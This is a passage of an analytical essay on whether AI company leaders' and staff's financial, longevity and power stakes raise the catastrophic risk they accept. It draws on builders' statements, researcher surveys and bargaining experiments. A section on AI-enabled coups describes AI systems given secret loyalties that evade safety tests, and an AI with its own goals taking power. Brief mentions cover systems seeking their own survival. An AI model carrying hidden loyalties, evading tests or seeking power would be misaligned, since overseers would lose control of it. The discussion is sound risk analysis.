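Trading shares could bring in far more, though good news about AI doesn't always raise their price. On Sunday 15 November 2026, four days before Anthropic listed, its mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to complete a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He messaged Dario Amodei to ask about announcing it, and made it public the day after the listing (Golden, 2026, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*).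 Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several computer checkers the next day (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Anyone who had bought Anthropic shares at the first day's close, expecting such news to lift them, would have been down 24% at the following week's low.

### Power over people without the system

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group take over a country. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the state and workers to keep the economy going. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. Once AI systems and robots can do those jobs, refusing is much less likely to stop a coup. The systems might be openly loyal to one leader. Or someone might train them to have a secret loyalty, which safety tests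 could miss and which the systems could pass on to others they help build.

Such a plot is easier if only one company's leaders have the best AI, because they can then plan, hack and design weapons with a skill nobody outside can match. Rival companies, courts and legislators with equally good AI can use it to detect the plot and resist. Davidson and colleagues think one company could quickly gain such a lead, because the first to automate AI research might improve its systems much faster than its rivals. Its leaders could then restrict the best systems to themselves and cite security as the reason.

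Mythos Preview was a small example of an exclusive capability, because hardly anyone outside Anthropic could use it before April 2026. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Claude Mythos* that the company could, in theory, have exploited the flaws the model found. Anthropic instead shared the model with defenders, and within two months the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

A company with excellent hackers is still a long way from being able to govern a country. It has no army, and its staff, its rivals and the government could all try to stop it. But Davidson and colleagues are worried about later systems that could replace soldiers and staff, so the weakness of today's models only partly answers their concern. A better answer is that such a takeover needs a long lead, machines that can use force, and a government that notices too late, all at the same time.

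The plotters would also have to trust their AI completely. They couldn't rely on many people to keep it under control, since the plan is to do without them. If the AI had goals of its own, the plotters might win power for it rather than themselves. A builder who takes that danger seriously has a selfish reason not to try, but one who recklessly tried anyway would put everyone else in even more danger.

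Wider access reduces the danger of a takeover but can create other dangers. Selling Mythos Preview to anyone with a credit card would have given it to criminals as well as defenders. Sharing models with the government is a compromise. Anthropic has promised the government expanded early access to some future models, and Gizmodo reported that Altman showed Astra to federal officials before its release. Such sharing makes it harder for a company to act in secret, but it could also help a president who wanted to seize power, a case that Davidson and colleagues also consider.

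Very few builders could expect to gain power this way. An ordinary engineer would have no more say after a takeover than anyone else and might lose her job to the same systems. The prospect matters mainly to founders and chief executives, who might accept more risk for power than for money. Even those who don't want power might hurry if they feared that a rival would abuse a system that no one else had, as the players in Tan's model do when they distrust a rival's safety.

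### What a lead does to the incentives

The prospect of using the strongest systems first makes a job at an AI company more valuable and gives employees more to lose by leaving. An employee who resigns can keep her vested shares, but she loses access to unreleased models on her last day. She can get similar access by joining another leading company, so the loss falls mainly on people who leave the industry, including those who leave because they think it is too dangerous. Even a very cautious researcher may stay because she wants to see dangerous capabilities early enough to warn people about them.

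Release dates show how long staff had a model before the public did, but not how much early access matters to them, how long a lead they expect in future, or what they would give up to keep it. An engineer might regard an unreleased model as a slightly better tool for work, while her chief executive might expect the same lead to decide who runs the world. Evidence about those expectations would have to come from builders themselves, for instance from their answers when asked how much extra pay they would want in return for using only public models.

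Early access also gives builders more reason to hurry a model's development than its release. An engineer who already uses a model at work keeps her access if its release slips by three months, and she keeps her advantage over outsiders for longer, though her shares may still give her a reason to oppose the delay. She does have a reason to want the next model finished quickly, and to start using it before the safety tests are complete. Some of the danger comes at that stage, as the break-ins during testing showed.

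From outside, a company that holds a model back for safety can look the same as one protecting its advantage. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that once AI can do the work of engineers and researchers, companies have a commercial reason not to sell it, because competitors could use it to catch up. For Mythos Preview, the safety explanation is convincing. The independent developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, thought the restriction was necessary because software companies needed time to prepare. Anthropic gave up general sales for two months, although its safety policy didn't require it to, and its partners included Google, a direct competitor. However, partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, while Anthropic's staff could use it for research.

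The motive for keeping Model 2 internal is harder to judge. Mowshowitz suggests that the model may be specialised for the company's own work, too dangerous to release, or likely to speed up competitors. The last two reasons can overlap, since a company that fears a race may sincerely think that helping its rivals would be unsafe, and would also benefit from thinking so.

Competition limits how long any lead lasts. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months. It priced Fable 5 at less than half the price of Mythos Preview two months earlier. By September, 9to5Google reported that Astra beat Fable 5 at operating a computer, at a lower cost.

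Those comparisons measure the lead in months and dollars, but its practical value depends on how much better the insiders' system is. If AI doubled the speed of AI research, a six-week lead would contain as much progress as 12 weeks do now. Builders' advantage over the public could then grow even if companies released models as promptly as they do today.

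## What builders say about wealth, longevity and risk

Only builders can say how much they value money, a longer life or a place in history, and they have good reasons to choose their words carefully. Amodei gave the news site Axios his 38-page essay *The Adolescence of Technology* before he published it in January 2026, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented it as a "warning to the world". Customers, investors, legislators and possible recruits all read such coverage. Journalists also tend to quote the most striking lines, which may not be the most informative.

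A statement is better evidence if the speaker expected it to stay private, or if making it could hurt them. Private notes therefore deserve more weight than unscripted remarks on stage, which deserve more weight than essays that advisers could edit. But even private notes rarely record the deciding factor in a decision.

### Brockman's private notes

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, wrote about money in notes to himself in September 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit. He was weighing terms proposed by Elon Musk, who had helped to create and fund it. Brockman wrote that this was the only chance "to get out from Elon" and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". Musk later sued OpenAI, and the judge quoted the notes in the January 2026 order that sent the case to trial,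 according to Fortune (2026).

In other entries, Brockman wrote that he couldn't see OpenAI becoming a for-profit company "without a very nasty fight", and that he expected Musk to say, correctly, that "we weren't honest with him", Local News Matters reported from the court.

Brockman testified in May 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026). Musk's lawyer asked why he hadn't given the nonprofit everything above his original goal. Brockman defended the stake as the product of "blood, sweat, and tears" and testified that his financial interests still came second to the nonprofit's mission (*Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*). He said it was "very painful" to have his journal read out, but he was not ashamed of any entry (Feedbagel, *OpenAI president Greg Brockman testifies in Musk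 lawsuit*). The jury rejected Musk's suit later that month (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), but its verdict was about Musk's legal claims and doesn't settle what motivated Brockman.

Brockman never meant to publish the notes, which makes them unusually good evidence that he had his own fortune in mind. They also connect money with a decision, since "the economics" was one of his two objections to Musk's terms. But Musk's lawyers chose which entries to read out, and the decision was about who would control OpenAI, so it doesn't show what chance of catastrophe Brockman would have accepted for a billion dollars. His goal is also a poor guide to his incentives today. He now has nearly thirty times that amount and is still working, so either he wants much more or money was never his main reason.

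In 2017, Page Hedley, a lawyer whom Amodei had hired at OpenAI to advise on policy and ethics, showed the company's executives how a coalition of AI companies might avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley told the New Yorker that Brockman kept asking: "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes this account and describes a long struggle between Amodei's faction, which put safety first, and Brockman's, which put business first and usually won. Hedley took one side in that argument and was recalling it years later. If he remembered correctly, Brockman resisted a proposal to reduce the danger because he couldn't see how it would help OpenAI win. That could reflect a personal stake, but an executive with no hope of a fortune might have asked the same questions when facing a competitor.

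### Curing disease, for everyone and for oneself

Builders usually describe longer lives as a benefit to humanity. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagined AI compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade, and thought people might live to about 150. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told *60 Minutes* in 2025 that the end of disease might be within reach in about ten years. He also founded Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company owned by Google's parent, so curing disease is part of his business.

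Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, predicted in September that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He wrote that he feels the urgency personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and because he himself survived an early-stage cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago. Two months later he added that he started out as a biologist hoping to treat diseases that had affected his family and himself, and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up that work (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

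Amodei told the story of his father's death, which a cure a few years sooner would have prevented, at the start of an essay in which he asks the industry to slow down. The death is an argument against delay, but a rough calculation shows that wanting faster cures is consistent with wanting to slow down. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of the world's population. Even if AI would have saved all of them, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost as long as it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. Amodei has put the risk of extinction at 10% to 25% and thinks that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong, so on his own figures a strong wish to cure disease is a reason to wait.

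Neither essay shows that he would accept a greater risk to live longer himself. The loss he describes, of a parent who died too early, is in the past, and he may be thinking mostly of other people's parents. But he expects to benefit too, and he probably couldn't tell by introspection how much of his urgency comes from that.

Altman put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, a company that hopes to add ten healthy years to human life, MIT Technology Review reported in 2023. The investment is better evidence of his interest in longevity than talk would be. But he may also want a profit, so it doesn't prove that he is trying to extend his own life, or show that he would gamble on AI to do so. If Retro can slow ageing without superintelligence, Altman has less reason to hurry superintelligence along, although OpenAI has also built a model to help Retro redesign proteins.

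According to Shontell (2026), in *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?*, he believes that AI will eventually lead to cures for all diseases. At 41, he has reason to be patient, because a healthy person of that age has only about a 0.2% chance of dying in a given year. That risk is low enough that a long wait is better in Bostrom's model if safety is improving steadily.

### Being there to see it

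Musk made the best-known remark about wanting to witness advanced AI. While demonstrating Grok 4, a chatbot from his company xAI, on 9 July 2025, he asked whether superhuman AI would be bad or good for humanity and answered that it would most likely be good. He said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen" (Fortune, 2025).

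In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, Marcus found Musk's remark terrifying because Musk had compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, and he took it as a sign of something close to reckless indifference. A milder interpretation is that Musk, who was 54, thought the technology was coming whatever he did and was glad not to miss it. The remark would show a high tolerance for risk only if he preferred watching a disaster to living in a safe world without superhuman AI, and he didn't compare the two.

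Musk was building the technology himself, so he can't have felt like a spectator. He made the remark unprompted at a product launch, where joking about humanity's doom does little to help sales. The remark is decent evidence that he values being present, but weak evidence of how much risk he would accept to be there.

Altman described a related motive more modestly when he told Shontell, "I know this will be the most important work I ever touch." He reportedly owns no shares in OpenAI, so the work itself may be a larger stake for him than money. That stake would also be hard to remove, because giving up such work is much harder than selling shares.

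Haggstrom suspects that Amodei, too, has a strong motive to press ahead, probably more from glory and ambition than from money. His main evidence is the end of *The Adolescence of Technology*, where Amodei writes of humanity finding the strength to prevail at the last minute and concludes, "We have no time to lose." Haggstrom takes this to mean that Amodei thinks of himself as a superhero. But a rousing final paragraph is weak evidence of someone's motives, and Haggstrom wrote before Amodei called for a slowdown.

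### How much risk builders say they would accept

In September 2026 Altman came closer than most builders to naming a limit. He told Shontell that a 10% risk of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade was unacceptable, and that OpenAI had never taken such a risk and never would. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026), a shorter account of the interview, reports that Altman considered no gamble with humanity acceptable and would have no problem going against his investors if he had to pause or stop.

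Those two positions are far apart. If no gamble is acceptable, nobody could build a system with even a one-in-a-million chance of ending the world. If only the 10% is unacceptable, he might still go ahead at 1%, which would mean 80 million deaths on average. In Fortune's transcript of the interview, Altman says the company "will not put the world in harm's way" to reach the benefits, which sounds firm but doesn't include a number either (*Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026)).

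On a Politico podcast a few weeks later, Altman said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to use it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*). He said he would accept "bounded risks", such as scams and hacks, but not catastrophic ones. He expected people to do "orders of magnitude" more good with AI than bad.

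This is probably how most people treat cars or the internet. But a builder is likely to survive a bounded disaster with most of his wealth, while other people suffer harms such as a hospital losing power. Altman may be right that the benefits are much larger overall and still be a poor judge of whether the people harmed would accept that harm.

Amodei thinks the danger of building AI depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, and he rejects the comparison to rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the right choices can make the danger very small, though never zero. He also writes that if Anthropic stopped believing it possible to build AI safely, "we would stop". He is right that the risk isn't fixed, but somebody still has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough. The condition for continuing is also easy to meet, since it could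 be possible to build AI safely even if the company's next model were dangerous.

Amodei and Altman agree that money distorts other people's judgment. Amodei wrote that "commercial incentives" can spur a race to the bottom, and in the January essay he described the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap", according to Quartz. It is harder to apply this to oneself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and has since given talks to staff at AI companies, told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the staff are always asking, "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?" He is a critic who thinks that staff involved in scaling up AI are doing something wrong, so he may notice doubt more than confidence. But he is describing conversations among colleagues rather than statements to the press, which suggests that some employees do question their own position.

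### Are the warnings a sales tactic?

Cynics think builders warn about extinction because it helps their companies. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, distinguishes three versions of this charge. The warnings might advertise the product, by implying that an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. They might distract people from present harms. Or they might persuade governments to license a few large companies and ban the rest.

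Alexander replies that the builders feared AI before they founded their companies. In October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology, he was debating at length how to prevent a superintelligence from destroying humanity. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies let safety slide. Altman and Musk also warned about AI before they founded OpenAI in 2015. Alexander adds that many experts outside the companies are just as worried, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, and Yoshua Bengio, an academic. Yann LeCun, the third pioneer usually named with them, runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried.

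This is a convincing answer to the charge that builders invented the danger. Amodei couldn't have been trying to raise his company's share price, because he didn't found it until eight years later. OpenAI's recent behaviour also fits badly with a plan to sell shares. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that Altman cited the work needed on safety when he ruled out a stock-market listing in 2026. The delay costs him less than it costs employees who own shares, and a company that wasn't ready to list for other reasons might prefer to cite safety. But an executive who thought that talk of extinction attracted investors would surely have tried to sell them shares while the subject had the public's attention.

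A sincere warning can still be useful to the person who gives it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing its own listing when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. If all the companies slowed equally, the leader would stay in front, and Amodei himself wrote that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, notes that Amodei's proposed limits depend on the whole industry agreeing. He did commit Anthropic to one step on its own, giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Altman and Musk both welcomed his proposal, which is some evidence against the theory that it mainly served the leader. Karpf's main objection, that no chief executive in that position should set the pace, applies even if Amodei is entirely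 sincere.

But Alexander's evidence is only about what builders believe, and a stake can also raise the risk they will accept. Suppose a researcher in 2013 thought the risk of extinction was 30% and would accept at most 20%, so she refused to build superintelligence and warned everyone she could. If owning a large part of an AI company had raised her limit to 50% by 2026, she would build it even though her estimate was still 30%, and she could sincerely give the same speech about the risk in both years.

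Her change of heart could also have an innocent explanation. In 2013 nobody was close to building superintelligence, so she gave up nothing by refusing, and it might have helped. By 2026 she may believe that her company makes the world safer by taking part, which is how Amodei explains the founding of Anthropic. Nobody could tell from her speeches whether she would have reached the same conclusion without shares or the prospect of fame.

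Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, writes that when people learn that AI builders believe their own warnings and are still going "full speed ahead", the natural reaction is to ask whether the builders belong to a death cult (Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*). He is replying to Alexander, who defends a plan in which careful companies build the most dangerous systems as early as they can, use their lead to make those systems safer, and release them only when a reckless rival is about to catch up. Buterin thinks this is much the same as an openly nationalistic race, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys accelerate to stay ahead of the bad ones.

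The comparison is a little unfair, since a company that used its lead for safety work would be safer than one that didn't. But the plan depends on the builders' opinion of themselves, and someone with a fortune or a place in history at stake has a strong motive to think well of his own company. General warnings about AI don't show whether that opinion is right. It would be more useful for builders to estimate, before a launch, how much danger their own system adds and to say how much they would accept. Altman has partly done this by calling 10% unacceptable. If he also published OpenAI's estimate for each new model, outsiders could see whether he kept to his limit and whether the estimates fell whenever a launch was close.

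## What surveys of AI researchers show

Respondents to an anonymous survey have no investors or legislators to impress, so their answers avoid some of the problems with builders' public statements. The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts sends to people who have published at the leading AI conferences. Most of them are academics with no ties to a company.

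### How much danger researchers see

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 survey round, whose results came out in 2026. Alexander reports that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 10% chance of AI leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and that 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. He expects researchers would give higher figures today.

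Estimates may already have been rising in 2024. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a year earlier, the median answer to a question with the same wording was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. If more than half now say 10% or more, the median has at least doubled. But small changes in wording also affect the answers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) put several versions of the extinction question to the 2,778 people in the 2023 round, and the share answering at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51%.

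Who answers can matter much more than how the question is worded. The audience at a public event at Harvard answered nearly the same question before the discussion began, and their mean estimate was 50.5%, three times the researchers' figure. That audience had chosen to attend, and researchers also choose whether to answer a survey. Only about 15% of those invited to the 2023 round did. Grace and colleagues tried to limit bias from self-selection and looked for signs of it, but the views of the other 85% are unknown.

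In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking researchers for probabilities at all, because doing so treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. In the summer of 2024 they emailed nearly 100,000 authors of AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% of respondents named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly think of AI as a normal technology.

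The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted related fears separately from existential risk, including losing control of AI (4%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1%). Together with existential risk, these come to at most 12%, half the share who worried about people misusing or over-relying on AI. Most researchers in 2024 were therefore worried about something other than an AI takeover.

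### Companies and universities

If personal stakes make people more willing to hurry, company researchers might want faster progress than academics do. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts when "we should build AGI". He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Preferred timing | Academics | Industry |
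|---|---|---|
| As fast as possible | 23% | 36% |
| Soon, but not as fast as possible | 28% | 29% |
| Eventually, but not soon | 40% | 29% |
| Never | 9% | 7% |

The gap is in the expected direction, but chance could easily produce a difference of this size. Only 18 of the 111 respondents worked in industry, and the industry percentages are consistent with 14 of them answering this question, which would make the 36% five people.

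The other answers in Field's survey are also mixed. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), industry respondents averaged 3.57 and academics 3.27 on whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks. But industry respondents were less inclined to say that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, averaging 1.86 against academics' 2.29. Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety research. Most respondents had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as their own survival. Two groups with identical finances could therefore differ in how much they worry because one has read more about AI safety.

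O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed far more researchers at companies, though these were still less than a quarter of their sample. Company researchers were more likely than those at universities to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, but they were also slightly more likely to name job losses as their main worry (9% against 7%). The company group includes researchers at any company that employs them to work on AI, and many of them would gain little if OpenAI or Anthropic did well.

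Whether researchers think AGI is inevitable may explain their attitudes to risk better than who employs them. About half of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents thought it was inevitable. They were more likely than the doubters to name extinction or loss of control as their main worry (5% against 1%), but also much more likely to want AI developed "as quickly as possible". The people in that half who worry may not be the ones who want speed. But someone who thinks AGI is coming anyway could fear it and still see little use in waiting, even if they work for a university.

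*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) covers AI builders more directly. It is based on interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025, including seven researchers at the leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. Twenty of the 25 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to it, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

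That does not fit O'Donovan and colleagues' expectation that the people closest to a technology will be the least certain about it. The company researchers attributed the difference to having watched earlier objections fail one after another. Sceptics among the interviewees said instead that companies dependent on investors have reason to exaggerate what their systems will do. Some company researchers also said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies, so the difference may partly predate the job.

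Academics are an imperfect comparison group because they have stakes of their own. One interviewee said that an academic who raises an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another mentioned fear of losing funding. If university researchers play down the danger to protect their reputations, comparing them with company staff will make the staff look more worried, relative to everyone else, than they are.

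### What ordinary staff believe

The claim that most employees don't share their leaders' fear of extinction is based on guesses in online discussions, some by staff, and not on a poll of any company's workforce. One OpenAI employee thought a large part of the reason for the difference was that many people who fear extinction refuse to join the company and others leave because of the stress.

Coxon had nearly the opposite impression. When he resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives and senior researchers who choose sensible-sounding words for the press express fear in private (Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026)). Both impressions could be accurate. Coxon worked on the main phase of training new models and presumably talked mostly to other researchers, but a company with thousands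 of staff also employs salespeople, lawyers and recruiters.

The largest public sign of staff opinion is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July. It warns of a "real risk" that AI progress will outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

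Kaplan's signature shows that a person with a multibillion-dollar stake can publicly ask for ways to slow AI development. But the statement doesn't call for a slowdown now, and the tools it requests would apply to every company at once, so signing didn't threaten any company's lead. The signatories are also a minority, since OpenAI and Anthropic alone have more than 9,000 employees. The rest may be unworried, dislike petitions, distrust the government or never have read the statement.

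### What the public wants

The public's wishes are much better documented. In an Associated Press poll from October 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans would like to slow development but not stop it.

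Researchers were more divided in 2023, when Grace and colleagues found them split over whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. They may have moved towards the public's view since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

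Part of the remaining difference comes from what each group expects. The polling company YouGov asked 1,770 American adults in October 2025 how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% answered "somewhat" or "very" likely (SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026)). "Somewhat likely" could mean 10% to one person and 60% to another, so the answer doesn't convert into a probability. Still, few people would call the researchers' 2023 median of 5% "somewhat likely".

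The public also expects less good from AI than researchers do. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their respondents with a 2023 official survey in the UK, in which 28% of people thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 9% of the researchers. In addition, 36% of the British public doubted that AI could have any positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers. People who expect so little benefit have good reason to prefer a slower pace, even if they would accept the same risks as researchers for the same expected benefits.

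### Why a gap in opinion doesn't measure a stake

These surveys group people by employer or occupation, which is a poor guide to what they own. A university professor may have founded a start-up, and an industry engineer may work for a bank. Even at leading companies, an OpenAI researcher and a Google DeepMind researcher with the same salary can stand to gain or lose very different amounts from the next release.

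The surveys also reveal little about risk tolerance, because they record how likely researchers think catastrophe is but hardly ever what probability they would accept. Field's question about timing comes closest, but a researcher could answer "as fast as possible" either because they think the risk is 0.1% or because they think it is 30% and would accept it.

Selection alone could explain any gap between AI company staff and outsiders. Suppose half of 1,000 graduates put the risk of catastrophe at 2% and the other half put it at 20%. If 40% of the first group and 10% of the second take jobs at AI companies, the new staff's estimates will average 5.6%, while those of the graduates who went elsewhere will average 12.8%. This gap would appear even though nobody had changed their mind or owned shares when they formed their opinion. The staff would look more worried than the outsiders if the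 two joining rates were reversed, as might happen if frightened people went to work on safety.

Staff may also give guarded answers. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing role in deciding what was appropriate (Fortune (2024)). A current employee interviewed by Field and colleagues, by contrast, said that leaders at their own company raised such worries themselves and encouraged discussion. People who talk freely to colleagues may still hesitate to answer a stranger's questionnaire, particularly if their job title and years of service would identify them.

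### A survey that could measure it

A more useful survey would ask the same person about holdings, beliefs and limits. Its main questions might look like this:

| Topic | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Holdings | How much of your wealth is in AI companies' equity, and when can you sell it? |
| Age | How old are you? |
| Estimated risk | How likely is an existential catastrophe if your company continues as planned? If it pauses for a year? |
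| Maximum acceptable risk | What is the highest risk at which you would launch a system if the alternative were never launching it? If the alternative were waiting a year? |
| Preferred pace | Should your company slow down alone? Should all companies slow down together? |

The risk questions come in pairs because a single number would mislead. Bostrom's threshold, for example, is 44% if the alternative is never launching and 9% if the alternative is waiting. Age matters because an older employee might want an earlier launch even without owning a stake in the company. The two questions about pace separate people who want to go fast from people who would gladly slow down if their rivals did.

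Researchers should ask employees these questions before and after their holdings change, so that they can compare each person's answers over time. If employees accept less risk after selling their holdings but don't change their estimate of it, that would suggest the prospect of gain had made them more tolerant. If their estimate of the risk rises, that would suggest motivated reasoning had kept it low, which psychologists can also test in experiments.

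Researchers could more safely compare employees whose shares become sellable on different dates under a fixed rule, as Anthropic's lock-up provides. Comparing sellers with non-sellers would be a mistake, because pessimists may sell first. News about AI could change everyone's views between the two surveys, so researchers would also need a group whose holdings stayed the same. If the acceptable risk fell from 8% to 5% among employees who could now sell, and from 8% to 7% among those who still had to wait, the best estimate would be that being able to sell lowered the acceptable risk by two percentage points.

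A standard survey technique could help employees answer sensitive questions candidly, such as whether they have kept quiet about a safety concern. Each employee privately flips a coin before answering. Those who get heads say "yes" whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly. Nobody can tell what an individual "yes" means, but if 60% say yes, about 50 points come from the coin and the other 10 from the half who answered honestly, so the true share is about 20%. The coin adds noise, so researchers in this example would need about six times as many respondents to match the precision of a direct question.

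Sample size would be a problem even without the coin. Researchers would need about 385 people in each of two groups to reliably detect a difference of ten percentage points, such as 40% versus 50% of staff favouring a slowdown. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 7.6%, which would mean about 400 respondents in total at a company of Anthropic's size. A survey with the company's backing might reach many more, but employees might then doubt that their answers were private. An outside organisation could ask for holdings in broad bands, which would be less precise but harder to trace to one person.

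Anthropic has already listed, so researchers can no longer survey its staff before the listing, but they could still do so before the later batches of shares become sellable. OpenAI's staff would be better subjects, because Altman has ruled out a listing in 2026, so there is still time for a first survey before the company goes public.

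## Experiments and pay studies from other industries

No AI company has given out shares at random to test whether owning them changes people's judgment, but researchers in other fields have come closer to such an experiment. They have randomly assigned people to opposite sides of a lawsuit and paid advisers to mislead the people they were advising. They have also followed executives after an outside event changed their pay or the risks their company faced.

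### Two sides reading the same file

In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), the economists Babcock and Loewenstein reviewed a series of experiments in which pairs of participants read the same file on a motorcyclist suing a driver for $100,000. Experimenters randomly assigned one participant to play the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Both predicted what a judge would award, earning a small bonus for accuracy, and then tried to agree on a settlement before legal costs reduced their money. The motorcyclists' predictions averaged about $14,500 more than the drivers'.

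Selection can't explain that gap, because nobody chose a side. Greed alone can't explain it either, because a participant who deliberately skewed the prediction risked losing the bonus. In another version, 28% of the pairs who learned their roles before reading the file failed to settle, compared with 6% of the pairs who learned them afterwards. Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that the bias comes from how people evaluate information as they take it in. Asking participants to list the weaknesses of their own case cut the failure rate from 35% to 4%.

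*Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) used a similar bargaining game, in which failure to agree led to a strike that cost both parties money. The more biased the negotiators' ideas of fairness were, the longer their strikes lasted. Babcock and Loewenstein describe the same bias among professionals in a field study of teachers' pay in Pennsylvania, where unions and school boards each named the nearby districts they considered comparable. The unions tended to pick districts that paid more, and strikes were more likely where the two lists differed more.

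This is the best evidence for motivated reasoning, and the mechanism should carry over to AI. An engineer usually owns her shares before she sees a new model's test results, like the participants who knew their role from the start. Test results can also be as open to interpretation as a legal file. But the experiments don't show how large the effect would be. A $14,500 gap over a $100,000 claim is no guide to whether a shareholder would judge a 5% risk to be 4% or 0.5%.

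In a lawsuit, each side also faces an opponent with the opposite bias, who will point out whatever it has missed. At an AI company, nearly everyone in a meeting may own the same shares. Their biases would then reinforce each other, and they could agree quickly instead of reaching an impasse.

### Advice from people with something to gain

Disclosing an adviser's financial stake can make the advice more biased. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure as a remedy using jars of coins. Advisers studied a jar up close and sent an estimate of its value to someone who had seen it only briefly and from a distance. The guessers always earned more for being accurate. When the advisers also earned more if the guesser was accurate, their estimates averaged about $16. When the advisers earned more if the guesser guessed high, their estimates averaged about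 $20 if the guessers weren't told about this incentive and about $24 if they were.

The guessers did discount the advice once they knew, but by less than they should have. Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why the advisers exaggerated more. They expected the discount and tried to offset it, and they felt that a client who had received fair warning was responsible for himself. The same researchers explored both reasons in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Disclosure can also pressure the listener. If a doctor admits a financial interest in a drug trial, a patient who refuses to join may seem to be accusing him of corruption, so she may join to avoid offending him.

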